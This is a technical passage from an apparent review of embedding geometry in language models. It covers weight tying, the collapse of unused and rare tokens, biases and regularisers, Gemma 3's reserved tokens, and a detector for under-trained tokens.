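
### Why a tied matrix resembles an output matrix

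Ordinary tokens receive both gradients, so it is less obvious which one shapes their shared vectors. Press and Wolf compared tied and untied LSTM language models. They computed the cosine distance between every pair of words in each matrix, then measured the rank correlation of these distances between matrices. The tied matrix correlated more strongly with the untied output matrix (0.65 in a small model and 0.77 in a large one) than with the untied input matrix (0.31 and 0.45).

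*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with transformers. The researchers fitted a map from each untied matrix to the tied one and measured the mean cosine similarity between each token's mapped vector and its tied vector. One version of the map could only rotate or reflect the vectors, and the other could be any linear map.

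| Tied and untied model | Map | Tied against untied output | Tied against untied input |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, OLMo-1B-0724 | Rotation | 0.669 | 0.420 |
| OLMo-1B, OLMo-1B-0724 | Linear | 0.719 | 0.525 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B, Pythia-2.8B | Rotation | 0.507 | 0.376 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B, Pythia-2.8B | Linear | 0.637 | 0.507 |

The models in each pair differ in more than tying. The two OLMo models share an architecture but were trained on different versions of the Dolma dataset. GPT-Neo and Pythia were both trained on The Pile, but they belong to separate model families with different vocabularies. Lopardo and colleagues also compared the tied Qwen3-4B with the untied Qwen3-8B, which differ in size and perhaps in training data. Each pair includes only one training run per design.

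The cosines can overstate how well the individual vectors match. Adam shifts the average unembedding away from the origin, and it should do the same to a tied matrix. If both matrices have a large average vector, a rotation can align the two averages, which raises the cosine for every token. Subtracting the averages first would remove this effect.

Nearest neighbours, which depend much less on a shared average, also suggest that the tied matrix is more like the untied output matrix than the input matrix. In the OLMo pair, the tied matrix shares 73% of each token's ten nearest neighbours with the untied output matrix and 50% with the input matrix. For Qwen3, the figures are 71% and 37%. For GPT-Neo and Pythia, they are 41% and 37%, so the tied matrix is only slightly closer to the output matrix in that pair.

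To find the cause, Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and measured the size of the gradient that the shared matrix received through the input and output layers. Over the first 1,000 steps, about 70% of the total came from the output layer. In the untied OLMo-1B-0724, the output matrix also changed faster than the input matrix. After 20,000 steps, its vectors had a mean cosine similarity of 0.56 with their starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input matrix. This gap can narrow by the end of training. In Pythia-1B, the final similarities were 0.21 for the output matrix and 0.32 for the input matrix.

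They then multiplied the input gradients of a tied OLMo-1B by five to try to increase their influence on the shared matrix. After 10,000 steps, they compared this matrix with the untied model's embedding and unembedding matrices at the same step.

| Tied model | Similarity to untied input | Similarity to untied output |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| Input gradients × 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 |

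Lopardo and colleagues take this as evidence that the balance of gradients determines the structure of the shared matrix. The changes are in the predicted direction but very small, and with one run per setting it is unclear how much change would arise by chance. The result even counts somewhat against the relative size of the gradients being the main cause. If the original ratio of 70 to 30 had persisted, scaling by five would have raised the input path's share to about 68%, but the matrix remained much closer to the output side.

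A more likely explanation is how the gradients are spread over the vocabulary. These runs processed about 2 million tokens per step, so a token that occurs once in 20 million receives an input gradient in roughly one step out of ten. It receives an output gradient in every step, and Adam scales up small gradients. A mean over the vocabulary gives that token the same weight as the word "the". A token absent from the data has an input gradient of zero, so its entire gradient comes from the output path. Multiplying the input gradient by five leaves it at zero, so rebalancing the two paths cannot prevent the collapse of absent tokens.

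Tying may also have a drawback for ordinary tokens. Lopardo and colleagues used the tuned lens, a method that trains a simple map from each layer to the model's final prediction and measures the remaining discrepancy. At the input layer, the discrepancy was about 9.2 bits for the tied version of OLMo-1B and 7.0 for the untied version. They acknowledge that later layers may make up for this. Scaling the input gradients brought no consistent gain on benchmarks, and perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, worsened from 35.7 to 36.6.

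Developers often tie the embedding and unembedding matrices in small models to save parameters, and untie them in large ones. The two matrices hold 73% of the parameters in the untied Pythia-70M, but only 9% in Pythia-2.8B. Qwen3 models are tied up to 4 billion parameters and untied from 8 billion. Gemma 3 models are tied even at 27 billion, so the input embeddings of their reserved tokens can collapse at every model size.

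### Does untying prevent the problem?

Evidence that untied models have a more even geometry predates these experiments. In *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) reported that large Pythia models are less anisotropic than similar models, meaning that their vectors are less concentrated in a few directions. They attributed this to the absence of tying. Godey and colleagues had asked a year earlier whether anisotropy is inherent to transformers.

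Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk cite the finding in support of their output-side account, although untied models also have an output layer and might be expected to show the same effect. The finding is consistent with their account if untying confines the shift to the output matrix. The shared push does not affect an untied model's input embeddings, so the representations built from them can be more isotropic while the unembeddings still drift.

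Direct measurements of untied output matrices support this reading. Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models of five sizes with and without tying, keeping other settings the same. In the untied models trained without a countermeasure, the average unembedding moved far from the origin at high learning rates. Kar's results for unused tokens under Adam also come from untied models. Land and Bartolo expect untrained tokens to share an output direction whether or not the matrices are tied.

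Machina and Mercer's comparison is also between model families, which differ in more than tying. Stollenwerk and colleagues' paired runs are better controlled, and each model has 47 padding rows. Measuring the cosines and distances among those rows in the tied and untied models would show whether tying affects the collapse itself. Under the theory, tying can affect it only indirectly, through the hidden states, because padding rows receive no input gradient.

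### A bias for each token

Some models add a separate learned number, a bias, to each token's logit:

$$\ell_i = u_i\cdot h + b_i$$

The gradient for $b_i$ is $p_i - \delta_{it}$, so the bias of a never-emitted token falls at every step of gradient descent. A bias of −20 lowers the token's odds by a factor of about 500 million in every context, without changing its vector. In a tied model, the vector could therefore stay near its random starting value, and the model would still receive distinct inputs for different never-emitted tokens.

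Weight decay would undo part of the benefit of output biases. If it applies to the unembeddings but not to the biases, the resting-point equation $\lambda u = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_n p_n h_n$ still holds, but the probabilities approach zero as the biases fall, and so does $u$. The unembeddings of never-emitted tokens still become equal, now at the origin, because a bias can replace the shared push but does not stop decay from removing the differences between them.

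A bias that starts at zero is also unlikely to account for much of the drop in a never-emitted token's logit. In the earlier example with 1,024 entries, the vector's movement under gradient descent lowers the average logit about 471 times as fast as the bias does. The vector still has a much larger effect under Adam, which can move the bias and every entry of the vector by $\eta$ per step. If the entries of the average hidden state are all about 0.68 in size, full steps in the vector lower the average logit by about $700\,\eta$, compared with $\eta$ for a full step in the bias.

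Experiments on word frequency support this. In *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022) trained translation models with Adam and found that the output bias hardly moved from its initial value, even when that value was zero. The models stored word frequency elsewhere. When the researchers instead started each token's bias at the logarithm of its frequency in the training data, translation quality was equal or better on five of six datasets. After they removed this bias from the trained model, the remaining scores no longer favored frequent words, which suggests that the bias had taken over storing word frequency.

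Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, measured the divergence between a model's average prediction and the word frequencies in its training data. They tested BERT, which has a bias for each token, and GPT-2, which has none. In BERT base, removing the token biases raised the divergence only from 0.20 to 0.23, while removing the bias of the final layer normalisation, a vector added to every hidden state, raised it to 0.39. Removing that vector from GPT-2 small raised the divergence from 0.14 to 0.83, but in the largest GPT-2 the divergence reached only 0.17.

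The layer-normalisation bias is a learned constant of the kind Land and Bartolo propose. It can favor or suppress a token only through its dot product with that token's unembedding, so using it requires the unembeddings to move. In GPT-2 small, these dot products had a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequency. BERT thus relied mainly on a shared direction, even though it also had a separate number for each token. But common words dominate this measure, so it is weak evidence about tokens that never occur.

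Neither experiment tests whether a bias prevents collapse. Meister and colleagues left the effect on the embedding space to future work, and they trained with label smoothing, which gives every token a small target probability at every position. Training then pulls even an absent token's unembedding towards the hidden states once the token's probability falls below that target. GPT-J and Phi-2 have token biases, but Land and Bartolo used the input embeddings to search for under-trained tokens in these models, so their results don't settle the question either.

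A direct test could fix the biases of held-out tokens at a negative value from the start and compare their vectors with those from a run without biases. The value would have to be low enough that Adam's rescaling could not offset it. In Lazić and colleagues' largest vocabulary, a token starts with a probability of about one in ten thousand. A bias of −5 would reduce this to about $7\times10^{-7}$, still well above a typical $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, so Adam could still take nearly full steps. At −20, the probability would be about $2\times10^{-13}$, and the steps would be roughly 50,000 times smaller than full ones.

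## Rare tokens and the whole vocabulary

A rare token is the correct next token only a few times in training. At every other position, the softmax pushes its unembedding away from the hidden state, as it does for a never-emitted token. Rare tokens make up a large part of most vocabularies, so if they behave like never-emitted tokens, the mechanism affects far more than a few hundred unused tokens.

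### The optimum for a rare token

Theorem 3 of Gao and colleagues compares a rare token with an absent one. It holds every parameter fixed except the token's vector $w$. A share $s$ of the training sentences contain the token. If $A(w)$ is the average loss on the sentences without it and $B(w)$ the average loss on those with it, the total loss is

$$(1-s)\,A(w) + s\,B(w)$$

The minimum $w_0$ of $A$ is the optimum for an absent token. The theorem assumes that $A$ curves upwards at a rate of at least $\alpha$ in every direction (strong convexity), that $B$ curves downwards at a rate of at most $\beta$, and that $|B|$ stays below some number $b$. If $s < \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, the rare token's optimum $w_s$ satisfies

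$$|w_s - w_0|^2 \le \frac{4sb}{\alpha - s(\alpha+\beta)}$$

To prove this, we move the vector from $w_s$ to $w_0$. This cannot raise $A$ and changes $B$ by at most $2b$, so the total loss rises by at most $2sb$. The total loss is also strongly convex, with constant $\alpha - s(\alpha+\beta)$, so it must rise by at least half that constant times the squared distance. Gao and colleagues add that two rare tokens have almost the same $A$, because few sentences contain either of them. The optimal vectors for both tokens therefore lie near the same point.

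The assumptions are hard to meet. The curvature of $A$ is the average of $p(1-p)\,hh^{\top}$, which goes to zero as the token becomes improbable. Where Theorem 1 applies, $A$ has no finite minimum, so $w_0$ does not exist. Weight decay fixes this by adding $\lambda$ to the curvature, but $\alpha$ may then be little more than $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, $b = 10$ and $\beta = 0$, the theorem guarantees a distance below 1 only for tokens that occur in fewer than one sentence in 40,000. The theorem also does not account for the rest of the network, which can learn to produce distinctive hidden states in the token's contexts.

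The two-dimensional example shows how loose the bound is. Again take a softmax denominator of 10 and $\lambda = 0.001$, and suppose a token is the target at a share $s$ of all positions, always in the context (1, 0.5). Setting its gradient to zero gives the following values.

| Share $s$ | Unembedding | Distance from absent token | Bound | Probability in own context | Probability in other context |
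|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−3.39, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 |
| 0.0001 | (−3.36, 0.03) | 0.035 | 1.5 | 0.0035 | 0.0034 |
| 0.001 | (−3.18, 0.24) | 0.32 | 4.8 | 0.0047 | 0.0037 |
| 0.01 | (−2.31, 1.36) | 1.7 | 15 | 0.0196 | 0.0050 |

The rarest token is practically absent, and the model has learned almost nothing about which contexts it appears in. The model gives the most frequent one a probability of 0.0196 in its own context, close to its true frequency there of 0.02. When the share $s$ is small, the actual distance grows in proportion to $s$, while the bound grows with the square root of $s$.

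Without weight decay, the rare token's probability in its own context settles at the true frequency, however low that is, while its probability in the other context falls towards zero. Its unembedding therefore grows along (−0.5, 1), and an absent token's grows along (−1, 0). The cosine similarity between these directions is only 0.45. In this example, a rare token's unembedding stays close to an absent token's only because of weight decay or because training stops early.

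### Many small pushes and a few strong pulls

A model with 50,304 output rows initially gives each token a probability of about 0.00002. At that probability, the pushes on one token over a million positions add up to about 20 average hidden states. Each time the token is the target, it also receives one pull of almost full strength toward the hidden state at that position.

Along the common component of the hidden states, the pulls outweigh the pushes from the start if the token is the target more than 20 times in a million positions. A rarer token's unembedding moves away from the common component until the token's average probability has fallen to its frequency. Its logit must drop by about 3 if the token is correct once in a million positions, and by about 9.9 if it is correct once in a billion. A never-emitted token has no such stopping point. Along directions specific to the contexts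 where a token is the target, the pulls are mostly unopposed because few other contexts produce pushes there.

Adam weakens the pulls relative to the pushes. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, a pull from a single large gradient moves a weight by about 5.8 times the learning rate in total, however large the gradient is. Steady pushes can move the same weight by up to the learning rate at each step, so Adam can drive a rare token's probability below its true frequency.

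### Freezing the rare tokens

In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) tested whether rare tokens affect the others. They trained a six-layer transformer with tied embeddings on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and divided the vocabulary into frequent (30%), medium (50%) and rare (20%) tokens. In ordinary training, the rare tokens separated from the rest first, and the other groups followed.

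The researchers then kept the rare tokens' embeddings at their random starting values throughout training. The table compares the two runs. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Isotropy is measured as in the Coupled Adam experiments, where 1 means the embeddings have no preferred direction.

| Token group | Perplexity (normal / frozen) | Isotropy (normal / frozen) |
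|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 16.58 / 16.48 | 0.43 / 0.84 |
| Medium | 224 / 234 | 0.29 / 0.65 |
| Rare | 814 / 3,018 | 0.20 / 0.83 |
| All | 20.77 / 20.78 | 0.29 / 0.74 |

High isotropy is expected in the frozen tokens, since random vectors have no preferred direction. The change in the frequent tokens matters more, because they trained normally in both runs. When the researchers froze the rare tokens only for the first part of training, the rare group's isotropy dropped steeply as soon as those tokens began training. The frequent group's isotropy then fell too, and the two groups became more similar.

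The influence probably passes through the hidden states. Once the rare unembeddings share a direction, the common component of the hidden states grows and then pushes on the whole vocabulary. The experiment does not isolate this route, and each setting ran only once. Total perplexity was the same in both runs, so there is little evidence that the distorted geometry harms prediction overall.

### Gating the push

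To find out which part of the gradient causes the change, Yu and colleagues split a rare token's output gradient into three parts. The first pulls the token towards hidden states where it is the target. The second pushes it away from hidden states whose target is a frequent or medium token, and the third pushes it away from those whose target is a different rare token. Blocking only the push from other rare tokens changed little. Blocking the push from frequent and medium targets made the rare group's perplexity almost ten times lower.

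Their remedy, adaptive gradient gating, weakens this push without removing it. It counts how often each token appears over roughly the last epoch (one pass through the data). A token that averages fewer than 0.03 appearances per step is treated as rare, and the method multiplies the push it receives from non-rare targets by that average. A second gate weakens the push that the rarest tokens receive from somewhat less rare ones.

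In a 24-layer model, gating lowered the rare group's perplexity from 439 to 75 and raised the isotropy of the whole vocabulary from 0.38 to 0.81. Total perplexity stayed at 15.51. The model predicted 345 different rare tokens, up from 91 and slightly more than the 300 in the human text, which suggests it now overestimates some of them. The embeddings also matched human judgements of word similarity better, with the rank correlation on one standard test rising from 0.34 to 0.55.

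For a token that never appears, the gate is zero, so the softmax would not move its unembedding and only weight decay would still shrink it. Yu and colleagues did not test such tokens, but gating should prevent the shared push from collapsing them. The drawback is that the model could then suppress these tokens only through its hidden states and the unembeddings of other tokens.

### A cone or a shifted cloud

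Researchers also disagree about the shape formed by the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. Gao and colleagues projected the embeddings of a translation model onto two dimensions and saw a narrow cone with its tip at the origin. Almost all pairs of embeddings had positive cosine similarity. They concluded that the vectors had lost much of their ability to represent different meanings.

Stollenwerk and colleagues describe later measurements that changed this view. The measurements showed that the embeddings are spread almost evenly around their mean, which has moved away from the origin. This shift raises the cosines between embeddings and makes a round cloud look like a cone in a projection that does not subtract the mean first. Unlike a real cone, the shift leaves the differences between tokens intact.

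Subtracting the mean is necessary to separate the two accounts, but the average cosine afterwards cannot decide between them. Abrahao proves that once the mean of $K$ vectors is zero and their lengths are equal, their average cosine is exactly $-1/(K-1)$, whatever their arrangement. Two sets of four points illustrate this:

| Points | Average cosine | Average cosine after centring | Spread along the mean | Spread across it |
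|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone: (1, ±0.1), (5, ±0.5) | 0.99 | −0.33 | 2 | 0.36 |
| Shifted square: (2, ±1), (4, ±1) | 0.83 | −0.33 | 1 | 1 |

The spread in each direction distinguishes a shifted cloud from a narrow cone. After centring, the cloud is about as wide along the direction of its mean as across it, while the cone is still long and thin.

By this standard the evidence favours a shift, with some stretching. Suppressing the shift with Coupled Adam removed most of the anisotropy in a small model. But the push is stronger on rare tokens than on frequent ones, so tokens should not all move equally far. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have much shorter embeddings than rare ones. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) notes that in older word embeddings, a few strong directions besides the mean also encode frequency. Anisotropy varies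 greatly between current models. Among the six that *Kronecker Embeddings* compares, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model.

### Cosine regularisation

Gao and colleagues tried to widen the cone by adding a penalty on the cosine similarity between every pair of embeddings. If $\hat{u}_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ scaled to length 1 and $N$ is the size of the vocabulary, the penalty is

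$$\frac{\gamma}{N^2}\sum_{i\ne j}\hat{u}_i\cdot\hat{u}_j = \frac{\gamma}{N^2}\left(|V|^2 - N\right), \qquad V = \sum_i \hat{u}_i$$

The cosine regularisation penalty depends only on the sum $V$ of the normalised embeddings. It would be at its minimum if half the embeddings pointed one way and half the opposite way, even though they would share only two directions. The penalty turns every embedding away from $V$. This spreads out tokens close to $V$, but tokens that already point away from it gather around $-V$. Cosine regularisation can therefore counteract a mean shift without separating the never-emitted tokens from one another.

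Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, prove that the method is not enough for an absent token. The penalty depends on the vector's direction, not its length, so it cannot stop the vector from growing. If $-V$ is a uniformly negative direction, moving the vector to infinity along it minimises both the loss and the penalty. They argue that $-V$ is likely to be such a direction, because the embeddings of tokens that do occur tend to point towards the hidden states.

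A second theorem gives a more general condition for the optimum to stay among the uniformly negative directions. A token meets it when its average probability exceeds about $4\gamma/N$, which is 0.0004 for $\gamma = 1$ and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Zhang and colleagues report that many low-frequency words meet the condition in trained models. This is puzzling, because in a model that predicts each word as often as it occurs, only words that occur more than once per 2,500 words would meet it.

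The practical benefit is also uncertain. Gao and colleagues reported that the penalty lowered the perplexity of a fine-tuned LSTM on WikiText-2 from 65.8 to 64.1. When Zhang and colleagues ran the model with and without the penalty in the same software environment, perplexity fell only from 64.30 to 64.13. They also found that a newer version of PyTorch could lower a model's perplexity by more than a point on another dataset. In translation, Gao and colleagues reported a clearer gain, from 27.3 to 28.4 BLEU.

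Zhang and colleagues instead use Laplacian regularisation, which pulls embeddings together when their tokens occur in similar contexts. In theory, this keeps the optimal embedding of an absent token finite, but their implementation applies the penalty only to tokens that are targets in the current batch, so never-emitted tokens don't benefit directly.

### Minority collapse in classifiers

Image classifiers have the same kind of output layer, with classes in place of tokens. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* analyses a simplified classifier in which each example's hidden state is a vector optimized directly, with limits on the average size of the hidden states and output vectors. Some classes have $R$ times as many examples as the others. In numerical solutions, the output vectors of the classes with fewer examples move closer together as $R$ grows and become identical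 at a finite value of $R$. The paper's theorem proves only that the differences vanish as $R$ tends to infinity.

Experiments with real networks showed the same pattern. A ResNet18 was trained on CIFAR10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, with 5,000 images in each of seven classes and fewer in the other three. The vectors of the three small classes became parallel when $R$ reached 5,000, which left one image in each.

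The experiments also included the limiting case in which the small classes have no images and so are equivalent to never-emitted tokens. The lengths of their vectors then differed by at most about 0.01%. These runs used gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, so they can be used to check the formula $e^{-S}$ for how much differences shrink. With the published training settings, the accumulated decay $S$ on CIFAR10 is about 7.6 with three large classes and 12.7 with five, because more images mean more training steps. The differences should therefore be about 160 times smaller with five. In ResNet18, the relative variation in length fell from $5.4\times10^{-5}$ to $3.5\times10^{-7}$, a factor of 154. With seven large classes it was $5.4\times10^{-8}$, about the rounding error of 32-bit numbers.

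Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found the exact threshold for a similar model with penalties on both hidden states and output vectors. With $N$ examples in total and $n$ in each small class, the small classes merge when

$$\sqrt{n} \le N\lambda_Z$$

where $\lambda_Z$ is the geometric mean of the two penalty strengths. For classes without examples, $n$ is zero and any positive penalty is enough, in agreement with the symmetry argument for never-emitted tokens. In a test with five classes of 500 images and five of 100, the formula predicted a threshold of 0.0033, and ResNet18's small classes merged at that value.

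The threshold does not apply directly to language models. With a billion training positions and a $\lambda_Z$ of one in a million, it would merge all tokens with up to a million occurrences. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) similarly predicts that even large classes collapse when the dataset is big enough and the penalty stays fixed. The simplified models penalise the length of every hidden state separately, so large hidden states increase the loss. A transformer's final normalisation gives hidden states a fixed length without this penalty.

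Context also gives rare tokens a protection that never-emitted tokens lack. *Beyond Co-occurence* studies next-token prediction where each context has its own single answer. Similar inputs cluster together early in training, but given enough capacity and time, the model separates all the representations equally. Abrahao proves that a model can use context to choose between two tokens only if the hidden states vary along the difference between the two unembeddings. That difference can be small. If a hidden state has length 32 and lies at 60 degrees to the difference, two unembeddings only 0.25 apart give logits that differ by 4, which makes one token about 55 times as probable as the other. Rare tokens can therefore have unembeddings that are close together and still be easy for the model to tell apart.

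## Unused tokens in released models

The 99 reserved tokens of Gemma 3 provide a test of the mechanism in models trained at full scale. For each of the four model sizes, Lazić and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between every pair of these tokens' vectors. They did the same for 100 randomly chosen tokens in ordinary use as a comparison. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the cosine between two random vectors, which is $1/\sqrt{d}$ at width $d$.

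| Model | Width | Unused, pretrained | Unused, instruction-tuned | Used, pretrained | Used, instruction-tuned | Random spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1,152 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.029 |
| 4B | 2,560 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.020 |
| 12B | 3,840 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| 27B | 5,376 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.014 |

The unused tokens are clearly correlated at every size. Even the lowest mean cosine, 0.23, is 14 times the random spread for a single pair, and a mean over 4,851 pairs would vary far less by chance. Gemma's used tokens look much like those of other models. *LLaCO* (2026) reports mean cosines between 0.016 and 0.030 for the ordinary input embeddings of eight released models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

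The unused tokens come close to sharing a single direction only in the 1B model. The cosine of 0.78 in the tuned 1B model corresponds to an angle of 39 degrees, and the cosine of 0.24 in the 27B model corresponds to 76 degrees. If the vectors have equal lengths, the distance between two typical unused tokens is 0.66 times that length in the tuned 1B model and 1.23 times in the 27B model, compared with 1.41 times for vectors at right angles. Lazić and colleagues report neither lengths nor distances for Gemma 3, so their measurements establish a partial collapse in direction but not whether the vectors also collapse in distance.

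The 99 tokens may also be a small sample of the empty slots. According to *Gemma 3 tokenizer vocabulary, as reviewable text (.spm)*, Gemma 4 reassigned 6,206 marker entries and turned reserved slots into named markers, which suggests that Gemma 3 has thousands of empty slots.

### Why larger models show less collapse

Width could weaken the collapse through the logits. A normalised hidden state has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, so in a wider model a shorter shared vector lowers a logit by the same amount. Between the 1B and 27B models, the required length falls by a factor of 2.2. Each token's random starting vector stays the same length or grows by the same factor, depending on how the developers scale the initial weights. The ratio of the shared vector's length to the random vector's should therefore fall by a factor of 2.2 to 4.7. The pretrained cosines imply that it fell from 1.94 to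 0.64, a factor of 3.

Width alone could account for the trend if all four models lower the unused tokens' logits equally far and their hidden states have equally strong common components, but neither condition is known to hold. The models probably also differ in their training schedules, since developers usually train larger models at lower learning rates and on more text. A lower learning rate shortens the common part. Longer training should have the opposite effect, because it gives the push more time to act and weight decay more time to remove individual parts. A larger starting scale makes the individual parts harder for the common part to outweigh. Comparing four released models cannot separate these influences. That would require training models of one width at several learning rates and starting scales, and models of several widths on the same schedule.

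In the pretrained Gemma 3 27B model, the part specific to each token still makes up about 71% of the squared length of an unused token's vector. If weight decay had acted as strongly as it did on OLMoE's input embeddings, it would have erased the starting differences between these vectors and brought their cosines close to 1. So either Gemma 3's embeddings accumulated much less decay, or Adam kept creating new differences by scaling each token's updates separately.

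### What instruction tuning changes

Unused tokens became less alike during instruction tuning at every model size, and their mean cosine fell by 0.10 in the 4B and 12B models. One would expect the opposite, because the shared push continues during tuning. Lazić and colleagues do not explain the drop. Either the shared movement went against the common part built up in pretraining, or the individual parts grew, perhaps again through Adam's separate scaling.

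Across the whole vocabulary, the change went the other way. Lazić and colleagues scaled the embedding matrices to the same overall size and computed their singular values, which measure how much of a matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. After instruction tuning, the two largest singular values were higher in the 1B, 4B and 12B models, but only the largest was higher in the 27B model. The increase was greatest in the 1B model.

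The reserved tokens cannot have caused this increase. If all rows had the same length, 99 of them would hold only 0.04% of the matrix's total squared length. The increase must come from many other tokens, and either a collapse of rare tokens or a mean shift of the whole vocabulary would produce it. In the 1B model, the tokens that became more similar were often HTML tags and non-Latin symbols. The cosine between a closing heading tag and a string of punctuation from web code rose from −0.044 to 0.273. Lazić and colleagues suspect that such tokens were rare or absent in the tuning data, but they could not check this. They doubt that the change does much harm.

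Instruction tuning does not always alter the output matrix. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) compared base and tuned models by the tokens that score highest along each of its 30 strongest singular directions. In Gemma 2 2B these groups of tokens stayed the same and their average cosine similarity changed by less than 0.003, while in Qwen2.5-1.5B several groups changed completely.

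Users noticed that the M2 models from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, could not write the name of the singer Ma Jiaqi, and the company checked the tuning data. The model knew facts about the singer and could produce the name before instruction tuning. But the tuning data had fewer than five examples containing the token for "Jiaqi". The token's input embedding barely changed during tuning, while its unembedding changed more than almost any other in the vocabulary. Before tuning, the unembedding's nearest neighbours were mostly other celebrities' names. Afterwards they included noise strings and markers for tool calls. The noise strings are consistent with the shared push, since the model probably never had to predict them. The markers are harder to explain if the tuning data contained many tool calls.

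MiniMax then repeated the tuning with about 500 more conversations in which the model had to copy shuffled lists of tokens. Each of the 200,064 tokens was a target at least 20 times. The table compares each token's unembedding before and after tuning.

| | Standard data | With copying data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine with pretrained vector | 0.9837 | 0.9992 |
| Lowest cosine | 0.329 | 0.971 |
| Tokens below 0.95 | 9,805 | 0 |

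This is strong evidence that the drift came from tokens not being targets, although the model had already learned to use these tokens in pretraining. Surprisingly few examples were enough. If MiniMax used Adam, the second moment may partly explain this. A single pull makes a token's second moment large, and with $\beta_2$ at 0.95 this holds back pushes a million times weaker than the pull for nearly 500 steps.

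### A detector for under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo use the shared direction to find other tokens that training has neglected. They start from a set of $n$ tokens known to be unused, such as reserved slots or rows beyond the end of the vocabulary, and average their unembeddings:

$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{ref}} u_i$$

They then rank every token by its cosine distance from this average, $1 - \cos(u_i, u_{\text{ref}})$. In the toy model, the unused tokens A and B average to (−0.5, −0.5). The cosine distance from this average is 0.29 for A and B, 1.71 for "river" and 2 for "city".

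Averaging makes the method work even where the collapse is weak. The unembeddings of unused tokens in the tuned Gemma 3 27B have a mean pairwise cosine of only 0.24, but the average of all 99 would have a cosine of about 0.5 with each one, because averaging cancels much of what differs between them. At that model's width, a cosine of 0.5 is far outside the range expected by chance.

A low distance only makes a token a candidate. Land and Bartolo test the 2% of tokens that rank as most suspicious by giving the model three prompts that should make it repeat each one. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% in all three.

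The method was validated on OLMo v1.7 7B, an open model whose training token counts were available. The indicators correlated strongly with how often each token had occurred, across ten orders of magnitude. Running the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens confirmed 191. The top 2% by cosine distance, 993 tokens, contained 177 of these, whereas a random 2% would contain about four. The figure usually quoted, 175 of 993, is for a different indicator, the length of the input embedding.

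Land and Bartolo compared several indicators on seven models. The table gives the number of confirmed tokens among the top 2% for each.

| Model | Matrices | Cosine distance | Cosine, average subtracted | Cosine, strongest direction removed | Euclidean distance | Input length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Tied | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 | – |
| Command R | Tied | 306 | 302 | 301 | 309 | – |
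| Command R+ | Tied | 75 | 79 | 74 | 83 | – |
| Gemma 2B | Tied | 3,161 | 3,310 | 2,889 | 3,052 | – |
| Gemma 7B | Tied | 800 | 802 | 797 | 800 | – |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Untied | 63 | 54 | 63 | 60 | 53 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Untied | 177 | 178 | 177 | 179 | 175 |

Subtracting the vocabulary's average unembedding hardly affects the results, so the direction that under-trained tokens share is not just an offset common to the whole vocabulary. The Gemma 3 cosines could not rule out that explanation. Euclidean distance works about as well as cosine distance, so under-trained tokens are also closer to the reference than ordinary tokens are. This is limited evidence that their unembeddings collapse in distance, because short vectors are close to one another even when their directions differ.

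### What the detector proves and assumes

If never-emitted tokens kept their random starting vectors, they would share no direction, and a cosine detector could not work. *From Where Words Come* uses three reserved tokens as references for such a detector, but describes their embeddings as unchanged by training. This can be true of input embeddings trained without weight decay, but not of unembeddings. *MUTANT* (2025) applies the same method to 1-billion-parameter models with tied input embeddings and unembeddings, using dummy tokens added for the purpose.

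The ranking does not identify the cause of the shared movement, because any process that moved neglected tokens in a common direction would produce the same order. The method also depends on reference tokens that are actually unused. Land and Bartolo found that several models had apparently been trained on tokens such as the mask marker, probably because web pages and code about language models contain them. They call the output-based indicators heuristic.

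In their full survey of 24 models, 6 tied and 18 untied, they confirmed under-trained tokens in every model. Tying does not predict how many there are. The tied Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed tokens and the tied GPT-2 Medium had 49, while the untied Qwen1.5 32B had 2,450 and the untied Pythia 6.7B had 14. The fit between the tokenizer and the training data matters more. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data, had 200.

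For the untied models, the survey chose its candidates by the length of their input embeddings, so most of those results are not evidence about the unembeddings. Among untied models, only Mistral and OLMo v1.7, both in the table, were tested directly. Land and Bartolo add that the first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, which made the output-based indicators necessary. This is consistent with the logic experiments, where the unembeddings collapsed in direction even without weight decay.

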